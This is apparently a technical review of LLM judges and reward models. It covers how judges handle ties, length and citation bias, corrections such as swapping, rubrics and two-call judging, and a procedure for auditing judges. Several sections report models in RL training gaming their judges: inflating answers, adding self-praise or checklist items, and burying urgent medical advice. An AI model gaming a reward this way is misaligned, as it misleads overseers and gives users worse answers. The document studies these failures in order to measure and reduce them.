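Both sets pass the first test, but only the set with the small spread passes the second. With the large spread, training would discourage green and blue almost as much as brown, and the model would learn to answer "red" every time. Malik and colleagues give this loss of variety as a reason for the test.

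The next table shows results for some of the strongest models in the study. The last column averages the scores on all six parts of the benchmark.

| Model | Type | Ties | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMUnit (Llama 3.1 70B) | Judge | 90.6 | 80.5 |
| Malik and colleagues' own (Llama 3.1 70B) | Reward model | 88.3 | 76.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Judge | 83.7 | 76.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 3.1 8B) | Reward model | 81.2 | 84.1 |
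| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Judge | 81.1 | 79.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Qwen3 4B) | Reward model | 67.4 | 75.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Judge | 67.2 | 75.4 |

Neither type was clearly better at Ties, and the model with the best overall score was about nine points behind LMUnit. With only 102 questions, differences of a few points could be due to chance. Training data seemed to matter a great deal. A reward model based on Qwen 2.5 7B scored 62.4 when trained on one set of preferences, 56.0 when trained on another and 87.6 when trained on both, although these are the best of several runs.

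Malik and colleagues also observed that judges often give coarse ratings. This coarseness may help judges on this test, since a judge that gave every right answer a 10 and every wrong one a 1 would get a perfect score.

Ties also does not isolate the effect of length. A reward model could score the answers "red" and "green" alike and still prefer a long explanation to a short one.

### Answers that grow longer in training

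Singhal and colleagues described length growth in 2023 in *A Long Way to Go*, a study of training with reward models. Recent experiments have also found it with newer models and with judges that apply a rubric.

*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO and rewards based on human preferences. The model's average answer on Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of difficult user requests scored by an LLM judge, grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A second version, trained with a reward that took length into account, averaged 1,178 tokens, and its benchmark score rose from 77.2 to 92.8. Most of the extra length was therefore unnecessary for a high score from that benchmark's judge.

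In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at what happens to quality. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions. For each answer, a judge checked a list of criteria written for that question, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria the answer met. They used a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A separate panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the results.

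At regular intervals, the researchers checked criteria that the training judge had just begun to mark as met. In the medical run with the weak judge, all three panel members rejected 39% of these verdicts at first and 65% by the end. With the strong judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. The better judge therefore gave the model far fewer grading errors to exploit.

Quality still declined in the medical run with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of the questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% without it. Answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The table shows the panel's average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, for that run's test questions and HealthBench, which was not part of the training.

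| Quality | Test questions, before → after | HealthBench, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 → 5.63 | 4.60 → 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 → 4.00 | 4.78 → 4.36 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 → 2.80 | 5.42 → 4.04 |
| Relevance | 5.91 → 4.82 | 5.82 → 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 → 5.61 | 5.11 → 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 → 3.89 | 4.64 → 4.41 |

The rubrics are a plausible explanation. About 90% of their weight was on criteria that ask for something to be present, such as a list of three symptoms, and less than 9% was on avoiding errors or unwanted content, so an answer could gain points by adding material and would rarely lose any. As training went on, answers that met more of the "present" criteria also tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53), while the other criteria showed no such relationship.

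Mahmoud and colleagues stress that these are correlations, and they ran each set-up only once. The panel's instructions may also have widened the drop in overall quality, because the judges had to rate conciseness and score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer.

Longer answers can come with real improvement. In *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), training on rubric rewards raised a model's benchmark score from 22.8 to 24.6, but its reasoning and answers became much longer. The researchers suspected reward hacking and then tested a length penalty.

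### Is length itself the problem?

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested several explanations for the decline. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions with GRPO, using a judge that checked each criterion separately and added up the points. A different judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then scored how many of HealthBench's detailed criteria the answers met, and how appropriate the answers were by a separate set of physician-written criteria.

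The score on the detailed criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. For example, the trained model answered "My baby has a fever" with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. One of them was that the advice to see a doctor should not be buried. In another case, the advice to call 911 came only after 2,165 characters.

Length seemed the most likely cause of the low appropriateness score, so the researchers halved the maximum length of an answer during training. Answers became 42% shorter, but appropriateness was still only 27.1. Fine-tuning the model on example answers from the same dataset, without rewards, raised appropriateness to 66.3, so the questions were not the cause either.

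How the points were added up made a larger difference. When each criterion earns separate points, an answer can make up for missing the decision that matters by including a reminder to drink water. The researchers kept the wording of the criteria but grouped them, and an answer had to meet every criterion in a group to earn that group's points. Appropriateness was then 34.9. It was 36.7 when the judge gave one score for the whole list. Both are well below the original 54.1, so the way points were added up explains only part of the loss.

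The paper describes length as "the vehicle, not the cause". That fits this experiment, in which training rewarded the model for earning easy points and longer answers had room for more of them. Length could still have a direct effect in other settings, such as when a reward model gives longer answers higher scores even if they contain nothing extra.

In a comparison of four fields, training on rubrics lowered the appropriateness of answers by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing.

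The choice of judge can also determine whether training appears to have helped. In blind comparisons without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model's science answers 1.2% of the time, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred them 90.3% of the time. In medicine, both judges usually preferred the untrained model's answers.

### Adding a known preference to the judge

In most training runs, nobody can tell which of a judge's preferences the model has learned to exploit, so Wang and colleagues added a preference on purpose. One judge scored each answer against a rubric, and a second judge added 0.5 to the reward if the answer had a particular feature. The four features were certain words, a blessing, praise for the answer itself and a specific format.

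Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on two datasets, one for following instructions and one for health questions. In six of the eight runs, the model learned to produce the feature, and the combined reward kept rising while the first judge's score levelled off or fell. The other two runs showed no such effect. The researchers suspect that the model rarely produced those features by chance, so it had little opportunity to learn that they earned a bonus.

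The exploitation began after 68 to 478 steps. It started earlier when the feature was more common in good answers than in bad ones at the beginning of training. This pattern is tentative because there were only six runs. If it also holds for length, models should start exploiting a judge's length bias early, since longer answers are often more complete.

Some of the damage was large. A model trained with a bonus for self-praise scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 47.4 for a model trained without any bonus. In the instruction-following runs, the self-praise bonus lowered the instruction-following score from 33.3 to 23.7, but the Arena-Hard score was slightly higher with the bonus (10.5) than without it (8.5). A benchmark that uses an LLM judge may therefore not show the damage if its judge also gives higher scores for the feature that the bonus rewarded.

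This is the clearest evidence that a judge's preference can change the trained model, because the researchers controlled the preference. But length was not one of the four features, and a fixed bonus of 0.5 may be easier to discover than a slight preference among equally good answers.

### Rewards from automatic checking

A rule-based check usually gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If six of eight answers are correct, each correct answer gets an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73, whatever their length or formatting. A judge that scored the six correct answers from 7.0 to 7.5 would favour some of them over others.

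*Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) explains that if all eight answers in a group are correct, the spread in their rewards is zero and the group provides no useful signal. This is a drawback for developers who want a model to keep learning from easy questions, but it also keeps ties from affecting the model's style. A model in training can also exploit a judge that has a reference answer.

Automatic checking can also cause problems. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) describes a model that learned to skip its reasoning when the reward depended on the outcome, so its responses shrank almost to nothing. With rubric rewards and no length penalty, responses grew until training became unstable. This is only a rough comparison of automatic and judge rewards, because the rubric set-up also rewarded the reasoning along the way.

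A program can also reward the wrong thing. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes cases where a model earned full marks for format while its accuracy stayed at zero.

Answers can grow longer even when the reward doesn't depend on length. The original version of GRPO averages the update over the tokens of each answer. A wrong answer with an advantage of −1 therefore gets −0.01 per token if it has 100 tokens, but only −0.001 if it has 1,000. This weaker correction per token can favour longer answers.

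Li and colleagues avoided this by averaging over all the tokens in the group. But that gives long answers more total weight than short ones, and *What Broke & Why* recommends averaging within each answer to stop length growth. The two recommendations conflict, so the best choice probably depends on the rest of the set-up. A study that attributes length growth to a judge should at least use the same averaging method in all its runs.

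### How well do static tests predict training?

Most evidence that judges prefer longer answers comes from static tests, where the verdicts do not affect the answers. The training experiments show that models can exploit a judge's preferences and that answers often grow longer under judge rewards. None of these experiments used a judge with a length preference of known size and measured its effect on equally good answers. The claim that a small preference on ties produces much of the growth is therefore a plausible inference from the GRPO formula.

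Static tests can also leave out cases where answers are equally good. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) removed human ties when they calculated accuracy, and discarded questions on which a model's answers were all right or all wrong. They argue that a reward model should be judged by the quality of the model trained with it. Among the top reward models in their study, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results after training.

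Malik and colleagues found a similar problem when they trained a model with each of 17 reward models using PPO, another reinforcement learning method. The model's average score on nine tasks was 54.1 before training. Nine of the reward models, with RewardBench 2 scores from 49.8 to 68.7, all raised that average to about 60. The reward model with the highest RewardBench 2 score, 72.9, raised it only to 54.5, probably because that reward model was built on a different base model from the one being trained. These runs cannot show whether a better score on Ties helps, because the reward models also differed in many other ways.

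*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used a more direct static test, editing 300 medical answers before any training and measuring how the reward changed. Naming an extra item from the checklist without explaining it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. Rewording an answer without changing its meaning raised the reward by about one point, so the gain from naming an item was much larger than ordinary variation, but the loss from deleting advice was not. These results matched the medical model's later behaviour, which was to add material and bury its main advice.

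The same test predicted results less well in other fields. Adding correct but unrequested material raised the reward by 18.9 points in writing and 17.9 in dialogue, yet training made answers more appropriate in writing but less appropriate in dialogue.

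## Which corrections work, and what do they cost?

A prompt can stop a judge from rewarding surface features, but a strict prompt may also make the judge declare a tie when one answer is better. Other corrections have similar drawbacks, and some raise agreement with people without removing the judge's preference for longer answers.

### Telling the judge to ignore citations

*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* measures this trade-off with a benchmark called TraceJudgeBench. One of its questions is whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The two answers being compared are both "yes" and give the same evidence, so the correct verdict is a tie, even though one answer repeats its source sentences in a citation block.

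The researchers built 200 such pairs from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. With a plain prompt, GPT-5.5 chose the answer with citations in 85.8% of its verdicts and chose a tie in the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the answer with citations in 50.9% and DeepSeek V4-Flash in 47.2%.

Added length did not explain this. When the researchers padded an answer without adding citations, each judge preferred the unpadded original in at least 92% of its verdicts. Answers with only source titles added won 58.8% of GPT-5.5's verdicts, so the effect seems to have come from the appearance of a source.

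The researchers then tried five prompts of increasing strictness:

| Level | Instruction to the judge |
|---|---|
| 0 | Choose the better answer, or a tie if they are equally good |
| 1 | Do not prefer an answer merely because it looks cited |
| 2 | Ignore citation format, length and polish unless they add necessary information |
| 3 | Judge correctness first, then use complete support or specific reasoning to break ties |
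| 4 | Declare a tie if both give the same correct final answer, even if one has better support |

With a strict prompt, all three judges declared a tie on every HotpotQA pair with equal content. To check whether this prompt also made the judges miss real differences, the researchers built 100 pairs in which the answers differed moderately in quality. In one pair, both answers correctly state that descendants of the Black Seminoles settled in Coahuila, Mexico. The answer without citations includes all the supporting evidence, while the one with citations leaves out a necessary part of it. Two annotators both preferred the complete answer in 91 of the 100 pairs.

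The table shows how often each judge chose the complete answer. Almost all the other verdicts were ties. The last column is for a two-call method explained below.

| Judge | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Two calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 2.0% | 99.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0% | 97.5% | 91.0% | 71.5% | 11.0% | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 99.5% | 96.5% | 82.5% | 79.0% | 15.0% | 97.0% |
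| Qwen2.5 14B | 99.5% | 97.5% | 89.5% | 90.0% | 25.5% | 98.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 100.0% | 99.5% | 97.0% | 43.0% | 52.0% | 96.5% |

The collapse at level 4 is expected, because the judge is told to declare a tie on these pairs. Level 3 is more informative. There the judge is explicitly allowed to choose the answer with better support, yet Claude declared a tie 28.5% of the time and Gemma 57%. GPT-5.5 lost almost no accuracy. Results also depend on the task. On 50 pairs about company finances, Claude still chose the better answer 94% of the time at level 3, but DeepSeek did so only 46%.

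The mild warning at level 1 may offer the best trade-off. In another 100 pairs, the answer with citations was slightly vaguer, but people nearly always called the pair a tie. GPT-5.5 chose the vaguer answer 50.5% of the time with the plain prompt and never with the warning. The other two commercial judges also stopped choosing it, and all five judges kept at least 96.5% of their correct verdicts on the moderate pairs. The evidence is incomplete because the paper reports results for only the plain and strict prompts on the pairs with equal content.

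In the moderate pairs, the worse answer always has the citations. A judge that always penalised citations would score 100%, so these pairs alone cannot show that a judge assesses the support correctly.

The paper also reports accuracy of 93% or more on pairs with one clearly wrong answer, but its tabulated figures are for the two-call method, so they don't show how accurate the judges remain with the strictest prompt.

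### Three meanings of a tie

A tie is correct when the answers have equal content, and reasonable when people see too little difference to choose. It is an error when people agree that one answer is better.

An overall tie rate combines these cases. People rated 9 of the 100 moderate pairs as ties. At level 3, Claude rated 42 as ties and DeepSeek 33, but only about five of each judge's ties were on pairs that people also rated as ties. Placing the ties at random would have produced three or four matches, so the judges' ties were not mainly on the pairs that people found hard.

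### Removing the citations before judging

The two-call method removes source titles and citation markers before the judge compares the answers. In the first call, the judge turns each answer into a record with fixed fields for the final answer, supporting facts, reasoning, missing support and unsupported claims. In the second call, the judge compares only the records.

This method declared a tie on every HotpotQA pair with equal content and kept at least 96.5% of the correct verdicts on the moderate pairs. However, the first call records what support is missing, so it may do much of the judging. The results do not show how much the second call contributes.

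The researchers also compared two systems that differed only in their citations. With a plain prompt, GPT-5.5 gave the system with citations 371 wins in 400 comparisons and judged the rest ties. With two calls, it judged all 400 ties. DeepSeek had little bias to correct, and its wins for the system with citations rose from 4 to 23 with two calls.

Two calls cost 5.3 to 5.9 times as much as one, or about $18.60 to $21.60 per 1,000 comparisons at GPT-5.5's prices. Comparing every pair of 20 models on 500 questions takes 95,000 comparisons, which would cost roughly $1,800 to $2,100 with two calls per comparison, instead of $300 to $390 with one.

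### Swapping, rubrics and step-by-step reasoning

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik compared several cheaper corrections on 400 pairs from MT-Bench. Swapping means running the judge with the answers in both orders and recording a tie if the verdicts differ. The rubric has five criteria, each scored from 1 to 5. The combined method uses the rubric and step-by-step reasoning in both orders. The table shows the judge's agreement with people, with its tie rate in brackets. People called 24% of the pairs a tie.

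| Judge | Simple prompt | Swapping | Rubric | Step by step | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% (3%) | 66.7% (14%) | 66.0% (5%) | 66.2% (3%) | 65.5% (16%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% (24%) | 58.8% (33%) | 60.0% (24%) | 65.2% (4%) | 69.5% (12%) |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% (4%) | 66.5% (21%) | 64.0% (6%) | 65.4% (11%) | 65.7% (21%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% (4%) | 68.0% (17%) | 67.2% (8%) | 66.0% (4%) | 69.5% (20%) |
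| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% (4%) | 68.2% (13%) | 65.5% (6%) | 65.5% (5%) | 71.0% (16%) |

With 400 pairs, the study could reliably detect only differences of at least about 4 to 5 points. The gains from the combined method for Claude and Flash are the most secure, because they remain significant after correcting for the 20 combinations of judge and method tested.

The results differ on LLMBar, a set of answer pairs with no ties. In each pair, one answer is clearly better but the other is superficially appealing.

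| Judge | Simple prompt | Swapping | Rubric | Step by step | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.5% | 76.0% | 84.0% | 83.5% | 76.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.0% | 70.0% | 74.0% | 87.0% | 78.0% |
| GPT-4o | 73.4% | 62.3% | 71.9% | 76.4% | 65.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.5% | 60.0% | 58.5% | 70.5% | 53.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.0% | 78.5% | 82.0% | 83.0% | 81.0% |

Swapping lowered agreement for every judge here. Step-by-step reasoning was the safest of the four methods, since it never lowered agreement on either set.

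### How much of the gain comes from more ties?

For swapping, almost all of it. Suppose the first call repeats the judge's original verdict. Swapping can then turn a winner into a tie, but it cannot turn a wrong winner into the right one. Every pair it newly gets right must be one that people had called a tie. The change in agreement is:

change = share of verdicts turned into ties × (q − r)

Here q is the share of those pairs that people called a tie, and r is the share on which the original verdict was right. Swapping gave Llama 53 more ties. It got 26 pairs right that it had previously got wrong, and 14 wrong that it had previously got right:

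53/400 × (26/53 − 14/53) = 12/400 = 3 percentage points

About half of Llama's new ties were on pairs that people had also tied, twice the share expected if the ties had been placed at random. On this data, a verdict that changes when the answers are swapped is therefore a weak but useful sign of a tie. On LLMBar, q is zero, so swapping can only make the results worse.

The calculation is approximate because a judge does not always give the same verdict twice. Flash gave 34 more ties with swapping, but 43 of its verdicts changed between right and wrong, so at least nine changed for another reason.

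The effect of the combined method depends on the judge. On MT-Bench, reasoning alone raised Llama's agreement by 1 point and Flash's by 2. The combined method raised Llama's by 4.5 points and Flash's by 7.5, and produced many more ties. On LLMBar, the combined method lowered Llama's agreement by 13 points and raised Flash's by only 1. Most of the gain for these two judges on MT-Bench probably came from ties.

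Claude is different. Reasoning raised its agreement by about 7 points on MT-Bench and by 13 points on LLMBar, even though its tie rate on MT-Bench fell from 24% to 4%, so it must have become better at picking winners. With the simple prompt, Claude had declared 98 ties and people had declared 97, but its agreement was the lowest of the five judges, so a realistic tie rate does not mean that the ties are on the right pairs.

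Declaring ties where people do helps an operator who wants to know when answers are equally good. But it does not make the judge better at choosing between answers that differ, and the study does not report agreement separately for pairs that people rated as ties and pairs they didn't.

Methods that raised agreement did not always reduce bias. The combined method gave Flash the highest agreement in the study but increased its preference for longer answers. Reasoning reduced the preference for markdown from +0.76 to +0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from +0.68 to +0.49 for Claude, but no method reduced length bias for every judge.

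### Finer scores and longer lists of rules

A judge that scores answers separately often gives two answers the same score. One remedy is to average the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. Suppose a judge gives one answer a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8, and another a 90% chance of a 7 and a 10% chance of an 8. The most likely score is 7 for both, but the averages are 7.4 and 7.1.

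Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found that averaging a judge's possible verdicts, weighted by their probability, was more accurate than taking the most likely verdict in 92 of 120 comparisons. On RewardBench, GPT-4o's most likely scores for the two answers tied on 17% of the pairs. The average scores picked the better answer in 72% of those tied pairs.

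Step-by-step reasoning often made this method less accurate. When the judges scored answers and the researchers used the averages, accuracy was higher without reasoning in 30 of 40 cases. Wang and colleagues suggest that writing out an argument commits a judge to its conclusion, so the judge's probabilities no longer reflect its uncertainty. When judges chose directly between two answers, reasoning usually helped, as it did in Soumik's study.

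These tests used models from 2023 and 2024, and every RewardBench pair has a preferred answer. Average scores are almost never equal, so this method would also produce a winner between two equally good answers unless the operator sets a minimum score difference.

Adding detail to the instructions can also make a judge less reliable. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to be Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, found that judges were more lenient about a rule when it was part of a longer list. For example, Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged an answer recommending melatonin for a 10-year-old when it checked only the rule on regulated advice, but found no violation when it checked the whole rulebook containing that rule. The problem grew with the number of rules, and prompts for structured reasoning did not reliably fix it. Clearer rules and further training of the judge helped.

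Mikhailov and colleagues found in *PRIMEAPE* that checking each criterion in a separate call did not improve preference judgements. Separate calls made little difference on average when judges gave only verdicts, and they lowered macro-F1 for all twelve judges when reasons were also required.

### Panels of judges

A panel helps if its members make different mistakes. If five judges are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 84% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the vote is still right only 70% of the time.

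In *PRIMEAPE*, a vote of the five best judges had a macro-F1 of 48.9, slightly below the 49.4 of Gemini 2.5 Pro alone. Adding weaker judges lowered the panel's score to 46.5 with nine judges and 45.7 with all twelve.

When two answers are equally good, a majority vote can strengthen a bias the judges share. If five judges each independently pick the longer answer 67% of the time, the majority picks it 80% of the time, because voting discards the minority's choices. Averaging the verdicts would keep the figure at 67%.

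*When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* (Podkopaev, 2026) recommends giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated. This stops several similar models from outvoting a different one, but it cannot remove a preference that all the judges share.

Panels may be more useful for reducing false alarms. MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, uses judges to look for rare failures. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Russell, 2026) describes how the company began flagging a failure only when repeated runs of a judge all agreed. It also chose a suitable model for each task and softened the rubrics. Together, these changes cut confirmed false alarms by 99% and raised the share of correct flags from 0.6% to 49%.

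The new judges still caught every case in a synthetic set of extreme failures. This does not show whether they also catch moderate failures, where strict prompts caused problems in TraceJudgeBench.

### Length-controlled win rates

Another approach leaves the verdicts alone and corrects the win rate afterwards. Dubois and colleagues developed the best-known version for AlpacaEval, which compares each model with one fixed baseline model. They fit this regression to the judge's verdicts:

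log-odds that the model wins = θ + φ × tanh(d / s) + ψ × γ

Here θ is the model's strength relative to the baseline, d is the difference in length between the two answers, and s is the standard deviation of those differences. The weight φ measures how strongly length affects the verdicts. Tanh levels off, so an extremely long answer has little more effect than a very long one. The last term allows for the difficulty of the question (γ) and how much it affects this model compared with the baseline (ψ).

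To calculate the corrected win rate, the researchers set the length term to zero and average the predicted chance of winning over all questions. Suppose θ is 0, φ is 0.6 and the last term is 0. When the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the log-odds are 0.6 × 0.76 = 0.46, which gives the model a 61% chance of winning. Setting the length term to zero lowers the log-odds to 0, so the corrected win rate is 50%.

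Dubois and colleagues reported that the correction raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. The correction needs no extra calls to the judge.

The correction's main assumption is that the effect of length in the regression is bias. If longer answers win because they contain useful information, the correction removes credit they deserve. The regression cannot separate bias from useful information unless quality is measured independently. It also requires the length difference between each model's answers and the baseline's to vary. If a model's answers were always longer by the same amount, the data could not show whether it won because it was stronger or because its answers were longer.

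The correction adjusts a win rate over many questions but does not show which verdicts were wrong, so it cannot fix a judge's errors when the judge picks the best of several answers or assigns each one a reward. On benchmarks with known answers, a similar correction by Remeli and Hardt made rankings slightly more accurate at best.

### How to audit a judge

Google published guidance on auditing judges in October 2026. According to Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, Google recommends scoring the same output several times to check stability and using chance-corrected measures to compare the judge with experts. It also recommends using separate evaluators for each criterion and comparing at least two different models.

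These checks can miss a preference for longer answers. A judge that always picks the longer of two equally good answers is perfectly stable, and two models with the same preference will agree. An audit therefore also needs pairs for which the correct verdict is known:

| Set | How to build the pairs | Correct verdict | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal quality | Change only length, formatting or citations | Tie | One version wins more often |
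| Moderate difference | Remove a necessary step but keep the final answer | The complete answer | Many ties |
| Known error | Change the final answer to a wrong one | The correct answer | Ties or wins for the wrong answer |

The third set matters because a lenient judge can look accurate on ordinary data. In AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, 14 models recognised valid feedback over 96% of the time but caught invalid feedback less than 25% of the time. If 90% of the feedback were valid, a judge with rates of 96% and 25% would be about 89% accurate while missing three-quarters of the invalid feedback.

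The audit has five steps:

1. Choose one surface feature, such as length, and build the three sets from questions like those the judge will face. In the second and third sets, give the feature to the better answer in half the pairs and to the worse answer in the other half. Otherwise, a judge could pass just by rewarding or penalising the feature.
2. Have people check the pairs without knowing which version is which. Remove any equal-quality pair in which they find a real difference.
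3. Run the judge on every pair in both orders, with a tie option and the prompt it will use in practice. Save both verdicts before applying any rule that turns disagreement into a tie.
4. For each set, calculate the tie rate and the signed bias, which is the share of verdicts for the answer with the feature minus the share for the answer without it. For the second and third sets, also calculate how often the judge picks the better answer.
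5. Repeat the test with the correction. Keep it if the bias falls on the equal-quality pairs without an unacceptable loss of correct verdicts on the others.

An unbiased judge has a signed bias of about zero on all three sets. Suppose a judge never declares a tie on the moderate pairs and picks the better answer 95% of the time when that answer is longer, but 80% of the time when it is shorter. Its signed bias is then +0.15.

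Rearranging the earlier formula for the margin of error gives the number of equal-quality pairs needed:

n = 1.96² × (d − b²) / margin²

As before, d is the share of verdicts that name a winner. The table assumes that the signed bias b is close to zero.

| 95% margin on the bias | Pairs needed without ties | Pairs needed with 50% ties |
|---|---|---|
| ±0.20 | 96 | 48 |
| ±0.10 | 384 | 192 |
| ±0.05 | 1,537 | 768 |
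| ±0.03 | 4,268 | 2,134 |

Judging each pair in both orders does not double the sample size, because the two verdicts on a pair are not independent. A few hundred pairs are enough to detect a large bias, but a small bias can still matter on a leaderboard. In the earlier example of two equally accurate models, winning 51.7% of the ties gave one model a 7-point lead. That is a signed bias of 0.034, and distinguishing it from zero takes about 3,300 pairs if the judge never declares a tie.

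For the other two sets, if p is the share of correct verdicts and n is the number of pairs, the margin of error on p is 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n). With 100 pairs and 90% correct verdicts, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points.

Human checking may cost more than running the judge. A study by Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology found that about 1,000 ratings can be enough if researchers divide them well between items and raters (The Decoder, *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds*). Finding the majority label takes many items with a few raters each, while measuring the range of opinion generally takes more than ten raters per item. Two checkers can remove pairs with an obvious difference, but they are too few to show that readers in general would find the answers equally good.

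An audit result also applies only to the model version the operator tested. Soumik used a general name for GPT-4o that can point to different versions over time, and TraceJudgeBench could not identify the exact version of Claude it tested. An operator who relies on such a name should repeat the audit regularly, even if the prompt has not changed.
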